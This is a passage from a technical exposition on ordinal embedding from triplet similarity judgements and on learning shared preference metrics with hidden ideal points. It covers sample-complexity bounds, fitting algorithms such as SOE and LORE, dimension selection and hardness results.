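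Let $J$ be the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, and let $\sigma$ be the mean squared distance between items. The differences determine the matrix $C = D - \sigma J$, whose off-diagonal entries average zero. The theorem states that if $n > d + 2$, then $\sigma$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $C$, so

$$D = C + \lambda_2(C)\,J.$$

For example, put four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Their squared distances are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, with a mean of 10/3. Subtracting the mean gives

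$$C = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -7 & 2 & 17 \\ -7 & 0 & -7 & 2 \\ 2 & -7 & 0 & -7 \\ 17 & 2 & -7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3. Adding the second-largest, 10/3, back to the off-diagonal entries restores the squared distances 1, 4 and 9.

This works because the matrix of squared distances for a $d$-dimensional map has rank at most $d + 2$. With more items than that, there must be a set of weights $v$, not all zero, for which $Dv = 0$. For the four items on a line, the weights are 1, −3, 3 and −1. From the item at 0, the weighted sum of squared distances is $0 - 3 + 12 - 9 = 0$, and it is also zero from the other three. Such weights always add up to zero, which implies that $Jv = -v$. Therefore

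$$Cv = Dv - \sigma Jv = \sigma v,$$

and $\sigma$ is an eigenvalue of $C$. To see why it comes second, write $C$ as $(D - \sigma\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top) + \sigma I$, where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the matrix of all ones and $I$ is the identity. The matrix in brackets has exactly one positive eigenvalue, and the next one is zero. Adding $\sigma I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\sigma$.

With real data, we have only estimates of the differences. The 2016 paper proves that the reconstructed map converges to the true one as the number of triplets grows, but gives no rate. Jain and colleagues proved a rate in 2017, using a version of the theorem for Gram matrices in which the missing constant appears as an eigenvalue $n - d - 1$ times. With 100 items in five dimensions, it appears 94 times, which makes it easy to pick out. Their bound on the mean squared error of the Gram matrix falls only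 as $1/\sqrt{|S|}$, so halving the bound on the root-mean-square error takes sixteen times as many triplets.

### Prediction without a noise model

In *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) ask how many triplets are enough to predict new ones from the same source. They make no assumption about the link function or about which questions people answer. Their main tool is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. Here it is the size of the largest set of triplet questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some map. Within such a set, knowing the answers to some questions doesn't help predict the others.

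For maps of $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, the VC dimension is of order $nd$ (or $n^2$ if $d$ is larger than $n$). A map has $nd$ coordinates, and each triplet depends on the sign of a quadratic polynomial in those coordinates. Hugh Warren's 1968 theorem limits the number of sign patterns that $m$ such polynomials can produce to $(8em/nd)^{nd}$. The number of possible answer patterns for $m$ questions is $2^m$, which exceeds this limit once $m$ is more than about $7.3\,nd$. For 100 items in five dimensions, any set of more than about 3,700 questions therefore has a pattern of answers that no map fits.

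Standard learning theory uses the VC dimension to calculate how many triplets are needed. To predict new answers with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, we need on the order of $nd/\varepsilon$ triplets if the data are realizable, meaning some map satisfies them all. If they are not, we need on the order of $nd/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error rate. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$. They avoid the $\log n$ in Jamieson and Nowak's minimum because they allow a fraction of the predictions to be wrong. When Alon and colleagues trained neural networks on standard image data sets, the theory predicted the networks' error rates well for a given number of triplets.

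The guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If nearly all the questions compare soups with soups, a map can have a low error rate and still put the desserts in the wrong places.

Near ties account for much of the difficulty. In *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) exclude them by considering only triplets in which one distance exceeds the other by a factor of more than $1 + \alpha$. For these triplets, with $\alpha$ up to 1, the VC dimension is at most of order $n/\alpha^2$, however many dimensions the map has. They also prove that this order is the best possible unless $\alpha$ is very small.

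The proof projects the map onto a line in a random direction. If a map satisfies a set of triplets with margin $\alpha$, its projection onto some line preserves at least a fraction $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha}{5}$ of the answers, slightly better than guessing. So if high-dimensional maps could fit every pattern of answers to a set of questions with margin $\alpha$, positions on a line could beat guessing by $\alpha/5$ on every pattern. But once the set is larger than a constant times $n/\alpha^2$, there is some pattern of answers for which no arrangement on a line beats guessing by that much, so no high-dimensional map can fit that pattern with margin $\alpha$.

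For a margin of 20 per cent, $1/\alpha^2$ is 25, so the new bound improves on $nd$ only when the map has more than roughly 25 dimensions. The improvement matters for neural network representations, which often have thousands of dimensions. In experiments with this margin, Arvanitakis and colleagues found nearly the same error on new triplets whether they fitted 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. They left near ties out of both the training and the test data, so the result covers only easy triplets and doesn't imply that the maps had accurate distances.

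### Flips and systematic errors

Flip noise makes all these tasks more expensive, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose each answer has the same probability $p$ of being reversed. A map that is wrong about a fraction $e$ of the true answers will disagree with a fraction

$$p + (1 - 2p)\,e$$

of the noisy ones. With 30 per cent flips, the true map disagrees with 30 per cent of the answers, and a map with a true error rate of 10 per cent disagrees with 34 per cent. The noise has shrunk a gap of 10 percentage points to 4. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so to detect a gap 0.4 times as large we need about $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many.

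A flip rate of $p$ generally multiplies the required number of answers by about $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is 2 at 15 per cent, 25 at 40 per cent and 100 at 45 per cent. As long as $p$ is below one half, the true map still has the lowest expected disagreement with the answers, so the errors average out, and with enough answers we will find a map that predicts as well as the true one. However, if the flip rate is constant, the errors give no information about the sizes of distances, because people make just as many mistakes on clear differences as on near ties.

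Systematic errors don't average out. When the data are not realizable, Alon and colleagues guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^*$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is the lowest error rate that any map in the chosen number of dimensions can achieve. More answers reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\varepsilon^*$. For example, every map contradicts at least one of the three answers about the lemon sorbet, the lemon tart and the ice cream cone. If the three questions come up equally often, the error rate on them can't fall below a third.

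A high error rate doesn't by itself identify the cause, since even the true map disagrees with 30 per cent of the answers when 30 per cent are flipped at random. A low error rate doesn't prove that the map is accurate either. If people consistently judge photographs of food by the colour of the bowl, their answers may fit a map very well, but the map will arrange the photographs by bowl colour instead of by food. More triplets will make that map more precise without correcting the error, because the best-fitting map is itself wrong.

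### Choosing a few landmarks

Researchers who can choose their questions can also save effort by picking a small number $\ell$ of items as landmarks and asking, for every item and each pair of landmarks, which landmark the item is more like. This design takes on the order of $n\ell^2 + \ell^3$ triplets. Arias-Castro showed that, with error-free answers, the map converges to the true one, up to a similarity transformation, as long as the landmarks eventually become dense in the region that the items occupy. The number of landmarks can grow as slowly as we like, so the number of triplets can be nearly proportional to $n$. With 10,000 items and 20 landmarks, the design uses about 1.9 million of the 500 billion possible triplets.

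This can be fewer than Jamieson and Nowak's minimum of order $dn \log n$ because their minimum is for determining every triplet exactly, including near ties that were never queried, whereas Arias-Castro only requires the positions to become approximately right. Jamieson and Nowak also simulated a landmark design, and determining every triplet with it took nearly as many queries as sorting all the items around every anchor.

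Ghosh and colleagues developed a landmark method for noisy answers. For each landmark, people judge which of two other items is closer to it. Solving an ordinary Bradley–Terry problem on these answers gives the squared distances from that landmark up to an unknown constant. Because the squared distance from landmark A to landmark B must equal the one from B to A, the landmarks' constants reduce to one shared unknown, which the method finds from the second-largest eigenvalue. The method therefore uses $d + 3$ landmarks, the smallest number for which the eigenvalue theorem holds.

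The paper proves that, for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, on the order of $d^8 n \log n$ triplets are enough to keep the average error in the positions bounded. In five dimensions $d^8$ is about 390,000, though the paper suggests that a better analysis would reduce this factor considerably. The method's advantage is its computing time, which grows only in proportion to the numbers of items and triplets. The paper's experiments include an embedding of a million simulated items.

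A person in a preference data set is much like one of these landmarks, because each is an anchor whose comparisons give squared distances up to an unknown constant. But landmarks are also items, so the distance between any two of them is measured twice, once from each. Responses never act as anchors in preference data, so there is no second measurement to relate different people's constants.

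## Choosing the dimension and fitting the embedding

Most fitting methods start with the items in random positions, calculate a loss that measures how poorly the map fits the triplet answers, and move the items a little at a time to reduce the loss. The methods differ mainly in the loss they use. Nearly all of them require the analyst to choose the number of dimensions in advance, and the triplets are less useful for making that choice than one might expect.

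### What the algorithm minimises

Take a map with the ramen at 0, the pho at 1 and the cheesecake at 3. Suppose someone ranks the pairs from most to least alike as ramen–pho, ramen–cheesecake, pho–cheesecake. The map has the last two in the wrong order, because their distances are 3 and 2. The stress, in the form that Haghiri and colleagues give, compares the map's distances with the closest numbers that respect the ranking, which here are 1, 2.5 and 2.5:

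$$\text{stress} = \frac{(3-2.5)^2 + (2-2.5)^2}{1^2 + 3^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.036.$$

Kruskal's own definition takes the square root of this ratio, which is about 0.19. Triplets with different anchors usually don't supply a ranking of all the pairs, so later methods compute a loss for each triplet and add up the losses.

Soft ordinal embedding (SOE), which Terada and von Luxburg proposed in 2014, uses a hinge loss. In the form that Anand, Helbling and colleagues (2026) give in *LORE*, a triplet with anchor $i$ whose answer puts $j$ closer than $k$ costs

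$$\max\{0,\; 1 + d_{ij} - d_{ik}\}.$$

The triplet's loss is zero if $k$ is at least 1 unit further from the anchor than $j$ is. In the example, the answer that the cheesecake is more like the ramen than the pho has a loss of $1 + 3 - 2 = 2$, and the other two answers have a loss of zero. Without the margin of 1, the method could reduce the loss to zero by putting every item in the same place. But any map that satisfies all the triplets can also reach zero if we enlarge it until every margin is at least 1, so a loss of zero gives no reason to prefer one such map to another.

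Probabilistic methods look for the map that makes people's answers most likely, so they need a link function. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019) set out two of these methods in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*. Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) uses the same logistic function of squared distances as Jain and colleagues. The crowd kernel method, which Tamuz and colleagues proposed in 2011, uses a ratio:

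$$P(i \text{ more similar to } j) = \frac{d_{ik}^2 + \mu}{d_{ij}^2 + d_{ik}^2 + 2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Both methods add up $-\log P$ over the triplets and minimise the total.

The two formulas treat distant items very differently. Suppose two items are 29 and 30 units from the anchor. Their squared distances differ by 59, so under STE people should almost never choose the further item, and choosing it adds 59 to the loss. The crowd kernel with $\mu = 1$ gives the two items nearly equal probability, so the same choice adds only about 0.7. One careless answer can therefore distort an STE map considerably. Van der Maaten and Weinberger, who proposed STE in 2012, also proposed t-STE, which replaces the Gaussian curve with a heavier-tailed Student t curve and penalises such errors much less. With one degree of freedom, its formula is identical to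 the crowd kernel's with $\mu = 1$.

### Comparing the algorithms

Some methods fit the Gram matrix, and others fit the items' coordinates directly. Fitting the Gram matrix can make the problem convex, as it did for Jain and colleagues, but the matrix for 10,000 items has 100 million entries, while a five-dimensional map has only 50,000 coordinates. The method must also ensure at every step that the matrix is one real points could produce. Fitting coordinates takes much less computation, but the problem is no longer convex, so in principle the fit can get stuck in an arrangement that every small move makes worse, even though a far better one exists.

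In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2023) compared the main algorithms and a neural network method of their own. They varied the number of items, the dimension and the noise, and tested with both many and few triplets relative to the size of the map. SOE did best overall, and simple methods that adjust coordinates directly generally beat newer ones that use neural networks or landmarks. Vankadara and colleagues explain this by the finding that many of the non-convex methods don't get stuck in poor local optima. Anand and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Bower, Jain and Balzano that supports this explanation in certain two-dimensional settings, where every local optimum is also a global one.

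### Why a good fit can't choose the dimension

With real data, nobody knows the right number of dimensions. Lohaus and colleagues point out that we can't choose it by how well a map fits the training triplets, because extra dimensions improve that fit whatever the true number is. The usual remedy is to hold back some triplets, fit maps with one dimension, two dimensions and so on, and check how well each map predicts the held-out answers. Accuracy rises until the map has enough dimensions for the data, then should level off, or fall as the map starts to fit noise.

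Held-out accuracy can show that a map has too few dimensions, but it is much weaker evidence of too many, because surplus dimensions can lower it too little to notice. On a data set of 190,376 triplets comparing 100 food photographs, a 15-dimensional SOE map predicted 82.3 per cent of held-out answers, and a map with about three dimensions predicted 82.5 per cent. The surplus dimensions did little harm because there were more than 100 triplets for each of the larger map's 1,500 coordinates.

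Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022) turned the comparison into a series of hypothesis tests. They fit a separate map for each candidate dimension and add a dimension only if it improves held-out accuracy by more than chance would explain. This needs many fits, and the analyst must choose the range of candidates in advance.

Lohaus and colleagues instead measure how stable the map is. They draw many random subsets of the triplets, fit a map to each, align the maps and record how much each distance varies between them. Suppose the distances from an anchor to two items average 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their formula divides the difference between the averages by the sum of the standard deviations, which gives 1. Under a normal distribution, this corresponds to an 84 per cent probability that the first item is really closer. These probabilities drift towards 50 per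 cent if the map has too many dimensions, because the items have room to move, or too few, because the triplets then conflict. In simulations, the average uncertainty was typically lowest at the correct dimension. The method can't detect errors that every map shares, such as those from an unsuitable link function.

### Learning the dimension with LORE

LORE (Low Rank Ordinal Embedding), which Anand and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, chooses the dimension while it fits the map. It starts with more dimensions than it should need, usually 15, and penalises the ones it uses. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row of coordinates for each item. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how widely the items spread along the map's main axes, and an unused dimension has a singular value of zero. LORE minimises

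$$\sum_{(i,j,k)} \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,1 + d_{ij} - d_{ik}}\right) + \lambda \sum_{r} \sigma_r(Z)^p, \qquad p = \tfrac12.$$

The first sum is a smoothed version of SOE's hinge loss. The second comes from the Schatten quasi-norm, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

With $p = 1$, the second sum would favor shrinking wide and narrow dimensions by the same amount. With square roots, it favors shrinking the narrow ones. Reducing a singular value from 0.01 to 0 lowers the sum by 0.1, but reducing one from 100 to 99.99 lowers it by 0.0005. At each step, LORE moves the items to reduce the triplet loss, then shrinks the singular values, the smallest ones most, and deletes any that would fall below zero. Anand and colleagues prove that this process converges, but not that it finds the best map or the right number of dimensions.

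In simulations with 50 items, LORE did well at recovering the true dimension up to about eight, while the standard methods used every dimension available. Anand and colleagues also built a more realistic test from a language model's numerical representations of 50 dish names. They reduced these to between one and ten dimensions and gave the algorithms 2,940 noisy triplets of the 58,800 possible. LORE's estimated dimension stayed close to the true one, and it predicted held-out answers better than the other methods.

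The results on people's judgements are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of held-out triplets that each method predicted correctly, with the average number of dimensions in brackets.

| Method | Food | Materials | Cars | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 82.5 (3.3) | 84.1 (2.2) | 52.1 (3.0) | 75.6 (27.8) |
| SOE | 82.3 (15) | 81.9 (15) | 53.2 (15) | 81.4 (30) |
| Crowd kernel | 82.8 (15) | 83.9 (15) | 54.1 (15) | 78.1 (30) |
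| t-STE | 82.8 (15) | 83.4 (15) | 53.7 (15) | 79.5 (30) |
| Hypothesis tests | 77.7 (1.5) | 78.1 (1.0) | 50.4 (1.0) | not run |

On the food and materials data, LORE matched the other methods' accuracy with far fewer dimensions. The hypothesis tests stopped adding dimensions too early and lost about five percentage points of accuracy. They also took about half an hour on the food data, compared with seven seconds for LORE. But LORE did badly on the musicians data, where it kept nearly all of its 30 dimensions and was almost six percentage points less accurate than SOE. That data set has only about nine triplets per coordinate, and Anand and colleagues consider it outside the method's intended use.

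On the cars data, LORE chose three dimensions even though it predicted the answers barely better than chance. Its penalty produces a compact map whether or not the data contain much structure, so the number of dimensions means little unless the map also predicts well.

Anand and colleagues could name LORE's first three axes for the food photographs: sweet to savoury, dense to light, and starchy to rich in protein or vegetables. The crowd kernel's 15-dimensional map had very similar leading axes, so finding them didn't require a compact map. Rotating the map changes neither its fit to the triplets nor LORE's penalty, so axes that mixed sweetness with density would fit equally well. The named axes come from the convention of ordering directions by how widely the items spread along them.

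### Too few dimensions

A few surplus dimensions do little harm if triplets are plentiful, but a large shortage can reduce accuracy to near chance, as Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo prove in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (ICML 2026). For every $D$ of at least 240, some set of triplets fits perfectly in $D$ dimensions, but no embedding with less than a certain fraction of $D$ dimensions satisfies much more than half of them. Placing the items at random along a line would satisfy about half.

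In the theorem, no map with $d$ dimensions exceeds an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ if

$$d \le c\,\varepsilon^2 D,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The limit on how far a map can beat chance therefore shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/D}$. Cutting the dimensions to a quarter halves it, which is a steady decline more than a sudden collapse.

The decline also appears in simulations. Arvanitakis and colleagues placed 1,000 points at random on spheres in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions, recorded a million correct triplets and fitted maps with fewer dimensions. At 5 per cent of the true dimension, accuracy was about 72 per cent, close to what the formula gives with $c = 1$. They also cite Takeshita and colleagues (2025), who found that removing half of the dimensions of text embeddings at random reduced performance by less than 10 per cent. Performance fell quickly only after about 90 per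 cent of the dimensions were removed.

Points scattered over a high-dimensional sphere are an unfavourable case because they use every dimension equally. The food photographs are a much more favourable case, because even the hypothesis tests' one- or two-dimensional maps predicted 77.7 per cent of the answers.

### A perfect fit to coin tosses

The proof of the collapse uses triplets with no underlying space. Arvanitakis and colleagues pick three of the $n$ items at random, toss a coin for the answer, and repeat this $Dn/240$ times. If $n$ is much larger than $D^2$, then with high probability some $D$-dimensional embedding satisfies every answer.

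They first show that the answers are unlikely to contradict one another. Each answer requires one distance to be shorter than another, which we can draw as an arrow from the shorter distance to the longer one. A contradiction is a cycle of arrows, like the one formed by the lemon sorbet, the lemon tart and the ice cream cone. A cycle is very unlikely because almost no distance has an arrow. With a million items and $D = 240$, there are a million arrows among 500 billion distances.

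Comparisons without cycles always fit a map with enough dimensions. We can extend them to a complete ranking of the distances, and Keller and Petrov proved that $n$ items with any such ranking fit in $n-1$ dimensions. For example, four items at equal distances form a regular tetrahedron. We can change the length of each of its six edges slightly, independently of the others, and still have a tetrahedron, so we can give the edge lengths any order. The same argument works for $n$ items in $n-1$ dimensions.

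To get from $n-1$ dimensions down to $D$, the proof uses a theorem that Avdiukhin and colleagues published in 2024. The theorem concerns the graph that links every anchor to the two items in its question. A group's density is the number of links inside it divided by one less than its number of items, and the graph's arboricity is the largest density of any group, rounded up. A realizable set of triplets always fits in four times as many dimensions as the arboricity. Random triplets spread their links evenly, so no group is unusually dense, and $Dn/240$ triplets are few enough that four times the arboricity is at most $D$.

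We still need to show that maps with far fewer dimensions fail. Any map chosen before the coin tosses should agree with about half of them. The probability that it agrees with more than a fraction $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of $m$ tosses is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$, which for 10,000 tosses and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. There are infinitely many maps, but their VC dimension, of order $nd$, limits how many different patterns of answers they can produce. If $m$ is much larger than $nd/\varepsilon^2$, even the best-fitting map can't reach $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. Since $m$ is proportional to $Dn$, this happens once $d$ falls below a constant times $\varepsilon^2 D$.

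The constants make the theorem weak at ordinary sizes. With $D = 1{,}000$, the construction has only about four triplets per item, and even a one-dimensional embedding could satisfy well over half of them. The theorem guarantees near-chance accuracy only when $D$ is much larger.

The first half of the proof has a more practical lesson, which Arvanitakis and colleagues also confirmed by experiment. They tossed coins for a million triplets among 4,000 items and, with enough dimensions, found maps that satisfied all of them. **A perfect fit is no evidence of a real metric unless the comparisons far outnumber the map's $dn$ coordinates.**

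For example, 100 items in five dimensions have 500 coordinates, so a perfect fit to 300 triplets would be unremarkable. With 5,000 triplets, Warren's theorem implies that fewer than one in $2^{1000}$ patterns of coin tosses fits any such map, so a perfect fit would practically rule out coin tossing. Held-out answers provide a more direct check, because no map can predict coin tosses that weren't used to fit it.

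### Why fitting is hard in theory but often works

Checking whether error-free triplets fit in $n-1$ dimensions is easy because it only requires looking for a cycle. On a line, the same problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

Errors make the problem hard in any number of dimensions. Arvanitakis and colleagues consider two kinds of triplet sets: those for which some map satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the triplets, and those for which no map satisfies more than $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, they prove that telling the two apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP as well, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result than random placement, even if a line would satisfy 99 per cent of the triplets and the algorithm can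 use more dimensions.

The proof starts from a ranking problem. Given constraints such as "$u$ before $v$", some of them contradictory, the goal is to find the order that satisfies the most. Arvanitakis and colleagues add an anchor and turn each constraint into a triplet that puts $u$ closer to the anchor than $v$. Only the distances from the anchor matter, and points on a line can have those distances in any order, so the best embedding satisfies exactly as many triplets as the best ranking satisfies constraints. If the anchor is a person's ideal point, this is also the problem of ranking responses from that person's conflicting preference labels.

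Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra proved in 2008 that the ranking problem is hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. In a unique game, we assign values to variables, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which hardly any can.

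Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026 and formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the Lean version covers the full statement, an efficient translation of the NP-complete problem 3SAT into unique games. Given this proof, the limit on fitting algorithms depends only on P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still listed as open in December.

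SOE can still fit food photographs well. The theorem concerns the worst case, and in its hard examples a good order is hidden among contradictions that look like random answers. People's answers usually have more regular structure. If their errors are independent flips, an item near the anchor wins most of its comparisons, so counting wins recovers much of the order. Having many triplets also helps. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite an algorithm by Fan and colleagues (2020) that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy on a line if the data include a constant fraction of all possible triplets.

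We can also recognise a good map without a guarantee, by counting how many held-out answers it predicts. A bad result is harder to interpret. If every method is right only slightly more than half the time, as with the cars, the answers may be mostly noise, or the algorithms may all have missed a good map.

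## Learning a metric from preferences when each person's ideal is hidden

Developers of recommender systems and reward models often don't need comparisons to place the items, because a product catalogue or a pretrained model already describes each item with a list of $d$ numbers. They still don't know how much each of these features matters to people, or what each person wants. The ideal point model represents the importance of the features with a Mahalanobis metric,

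$$\|x-y\|_M^2 = (x-y)^\top M\,(x-y),$$

which everyone shares, and gives each person $k$ their own ideal point $u_k$. If we could see the anchors, as in similarity data, every answer would tell us about $M$ alone, and Tatli and colleagues show that on the order of $d^2$ triplets would be enough to predict well. With preference labels, the same answers have to determine the ideal points too.

### Making the problem linear

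Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the difference between a person's squared distances to items $i$ and $j$. The person prefers $i$ if $\delta_{ij}$ is negative. Multiplying out the squared distance to item $i$ gives

$$\|x_i-u\|_M^2 = x_i^\top M x_i - 2x_i^\top M u + u^\top M u.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the item, so it cancels when we subtract the squared distance to item $j$. Xu and Davenport used this cancellation in 2020 to learn one person's metric and ideal together. The remaining difficulty is the product $Mu$, which multiplies one unknown by another. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, removed it by treating the product as an unknown in its own right. With $v = -2Mu$,

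$$\delta_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_i - x_j^\top M x_j + (x_i - x_j)^\top v.$$

The items' features are known, so this equation is linear in $M$ and $v$. Once we have both, we can recover the ideal as $u = -\tfrac12 M^{-1}v$, provided that $M$ gives every direction some weight. If a direction has zero weight, we can't locate the ideal along it, but the ideal's position there doesn't affect preferences either.

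Suppose responses differ only in length, measured in hundreds of words, so that $M$ is a single number $m$. Someone compares a response of length 1 with one of length 2, and the longer one is closer to their ideal by 1 unit of squared distance. The equation is

$$-3m - v = 1.$$

One solution is $m = 1$ with an ideal of 200 words, and another is $m = 0.1$ with an ideal of 650 words. Comparing a 200-word response with a 400-word one separates them. In the first case the person prefers the 200-word response by 4 units, and in the second they prefer the 400-word response by 1.4. Two different questions therefore determine both $m$ and the ideal. If a second person shares $m$, one question is enough to find their ideal.

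### One person's metric

Xu and Davenport's method uses a formula that gives the best-fitting ideal for any given $M$. Substituting this formula leaves a condition on $M$ alone. A convex program then finds a metric and a set of item distances that agree with the person's choices, and the ideal is estimated last. The analyst can also alternate between improving the metric and improving the ideal. In simulations with 100 items in five dimensions, alternating reduced the error in the ideal by up to nearly 60 per cent when the person had made between 40 and 200 comparisons. With fewer comparisons there was too little information to improve the estimate, and with more the first estimate was already accurate.

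They also applied the method to admissions records from a PhD programme. For 88 ranked applicants with four features each, fewer than 20 per cent of the possible comparisons were enough to identify over 90 per cent of the top 22.

The fitted ideal was less convincing. In a related data set, Xu and Davenport formed comparisons by assuming that the department preferred applicants with fellowships to other admitted applicants, and preferred both to those it rejected. The fitted ideal applicant had a quantitative test score of 162.5 and a verbal score of 158, both out of 170, and a grade average of 4.06 on a four-point scale. Xu and Davenport expected the true ideal to be the maximum on every feature. They point out that many rejected applicants had better test scores than some fellowship holders, presumably because the department also considered things the features leave out. The model can fit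 such cases only by placing the ideal at a lower score.

### Sharing the cost of the metric

A symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has $D = d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, and each person's $v$ has $d$. With $K$ people there are

$$D + dK$$

unknowns, and we need at least as many measurements. For ten features, $D = 55$, so one person alone must supply 65 measurements. If 55 people share the metric, there are $55 + 550 = 605$ unknowns, and 11 measurements from each person are enough. Ten of the 11 go towards the person's own ideal, and the remaining one contributes to the metric. Canal and colleagues describe the metric as coming "for free" when there are many people, because the number of answers per person is then close to what the ideal would require anyway.

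They also give a set of questions that achieves the minimum. With the items numbered from 1 to 66, everyone compares item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3, and so on up to items 10 and 11. The first person then compares items 11 and 12, the second compares items 12 and 13, and so on, up to the fifty-fifth, who compares items 65 and 66. For almost any placement of the items, these 605 measurements have exactly one solution.

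The choice of questions matters as well as their number. Canal and colleagues found a set of questions for three people and two features that meets all their necessary conditions, including the number of measurements and items, but still leaves the metric undetermined. Random questions can also work, but guaranteeing this takes more of them. For one person and ten features, their bound implies that about 415 random comparisons among 107 items determine both the metric and the person's ideal with 95 per cent probability. They conjecture that a similar result holds when there are many people.

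At least 66 items are needed, however many people answer questions. Suppose one person had answered everybody's questions. If those questions couldn't determine $M$ and a single $v$, we could change $M$, change everyone's $v$ by the same amount, and leave every answer as it was. The questions must therefore include 65 independent differences between items. Only $n - 1$ of the differences among $n$ items are independent, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

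This requirement grows with the square of the number of features. A language model's representation of a response might contain 4,096 numbers, and an unrestricted metric on them would require about 8.4 million different responses. Canal and colleagues conjecture that far fewer would be enough if the metric depended on only a few combinations of features.

### Yes-or-no answers

All these counts assume that people report $\delta_{ij}$ exactly. In practice, people only choose which response they prefer, not by how many units of squared distance, and their choices are sometimes inconsistent.

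For such labels, Canal and colleagues replace the equations with a loss that penalises wrong predictions. The problem is still convex, because the predicted difference is linear in $M$ and $v$. They prove that the number of labels needed for a given excess risk grows, apart from logarithms, as

$$d^2 + Kd,$$

or $d + d^2/K$ per person. This is the same pattern as for exact measurements. As with triplets, it is no guide to how many labels to collect. For ten features and 55 people, it gives about 12 labels each, but with its constants included, the bound's leading term requires 78 million labels for an excess risk of 0.1, or 1.4 million from each person.

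The bound also has a floor if every person answers the same number of questions, $m$. It is then roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + d^2/K}{m}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{d/m}$ as the number of people grows. Each new person brings another ideal to estimate, so beyond a certain point only more answers per person can lower the bound.

Finding the true metric, unlike predicting choices, requires knowing the link function. If we know it and have at least $D + d + 1$ suitably varied items, the estimates of $M$ and $v$ converge to the true values as we collect more labels. As with triplets, the guarantee weakens when people's preferences are very clear. It also depends on how varied the items are, and Canal and colleagues leave open how this dependence changes with the number of features. Xu and Davenport note that error-free choices determine $M$ only up to a constant factor, since doubling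 $M$ changes neither the ideal nor the ranking. As in ordinal embedding, noisy choices with a known link function also determine the scale.

If the metric has a low rank $r$, meaning that only $r$ combinations of features matter, the number of labels needed grows as $dr + Kr$. Each person then needs on the order of $r$ labels instead of $d$. The proof requires at least on the order of $d^2$ people, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, though Canal and colleagues believe that order $d$ would be enough. In simulations with ten people, ten features and a metric of rank 1, the method that predicted best encouraged the metric and everyone's $v$ to share the same few dimensions.

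### A test on colour preferences

Canal and colleagues tested the shared metric on data from a 2010 study by Palmer and Schloss, in which 48 people judged 37 colours. Each colour is a point in CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. Its designers intended equal distances to look like equally large differences. Each person had compared every pair of colours in both orders, giving 1,332 answers. Canal and colleagues trained on up to 300 answers per person, predicted the other 1,032, and repeated this for 30 random splits.

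Learning a metric along with the ideals gave much better predictions than learning only the ideals and using ordinary distance in the colour space. The learned metric gave most of its weight to lightness. Two colours can therefore look very different without differing much in appeal, so even a good model of perceived similarity may be the wrong metric for preferences.

Whether a shared metric or 48 separate ones predicted better depended on the amount of data. The shared metric was slightly better with fewer than 20 pairs per person, but the separate metrics were better with many more. Canal and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a metric for three features requires only six numbers, and 300 answers are plenty to estimate them. But if everyone weighed the features in the same way, separate metrics should at best have matched the shared one. Their advantage suggests that people's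 metrics differ, and that the shared metric is a useful average when data are scarce. Canal and colleagues warn that such an average may mostly fit the majority, and recommend checking how well it works for the people it fits worst.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because every colour appeared in both the training and the test data. With 300 training answers, between a fifth and a quarter of the test questions were training questions with the colours in reverse order. The results therefore don't show how well the metric would predict choices between colours that nobody had judged.

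### Too few answers from each person

In the design with 55 people, each person gave 11 answers, one more than the number of features $d$. Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, a larger crowd can't make up for fewer answers per person. If each person compares at most $d$ pairs of items, every metric fits the answers perfectly, even with infinitely many people and exact measurements. The theorem requires the items to be in general position, meaning that any $d$ differences between compared items are linearly independent unless the comparisons form a cycle. Almost every finite set of items meets this condition.

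For the proof, choose any wrong metric $M'$. To explain one person's answers with it, we need a vector $v'$ that satisfies

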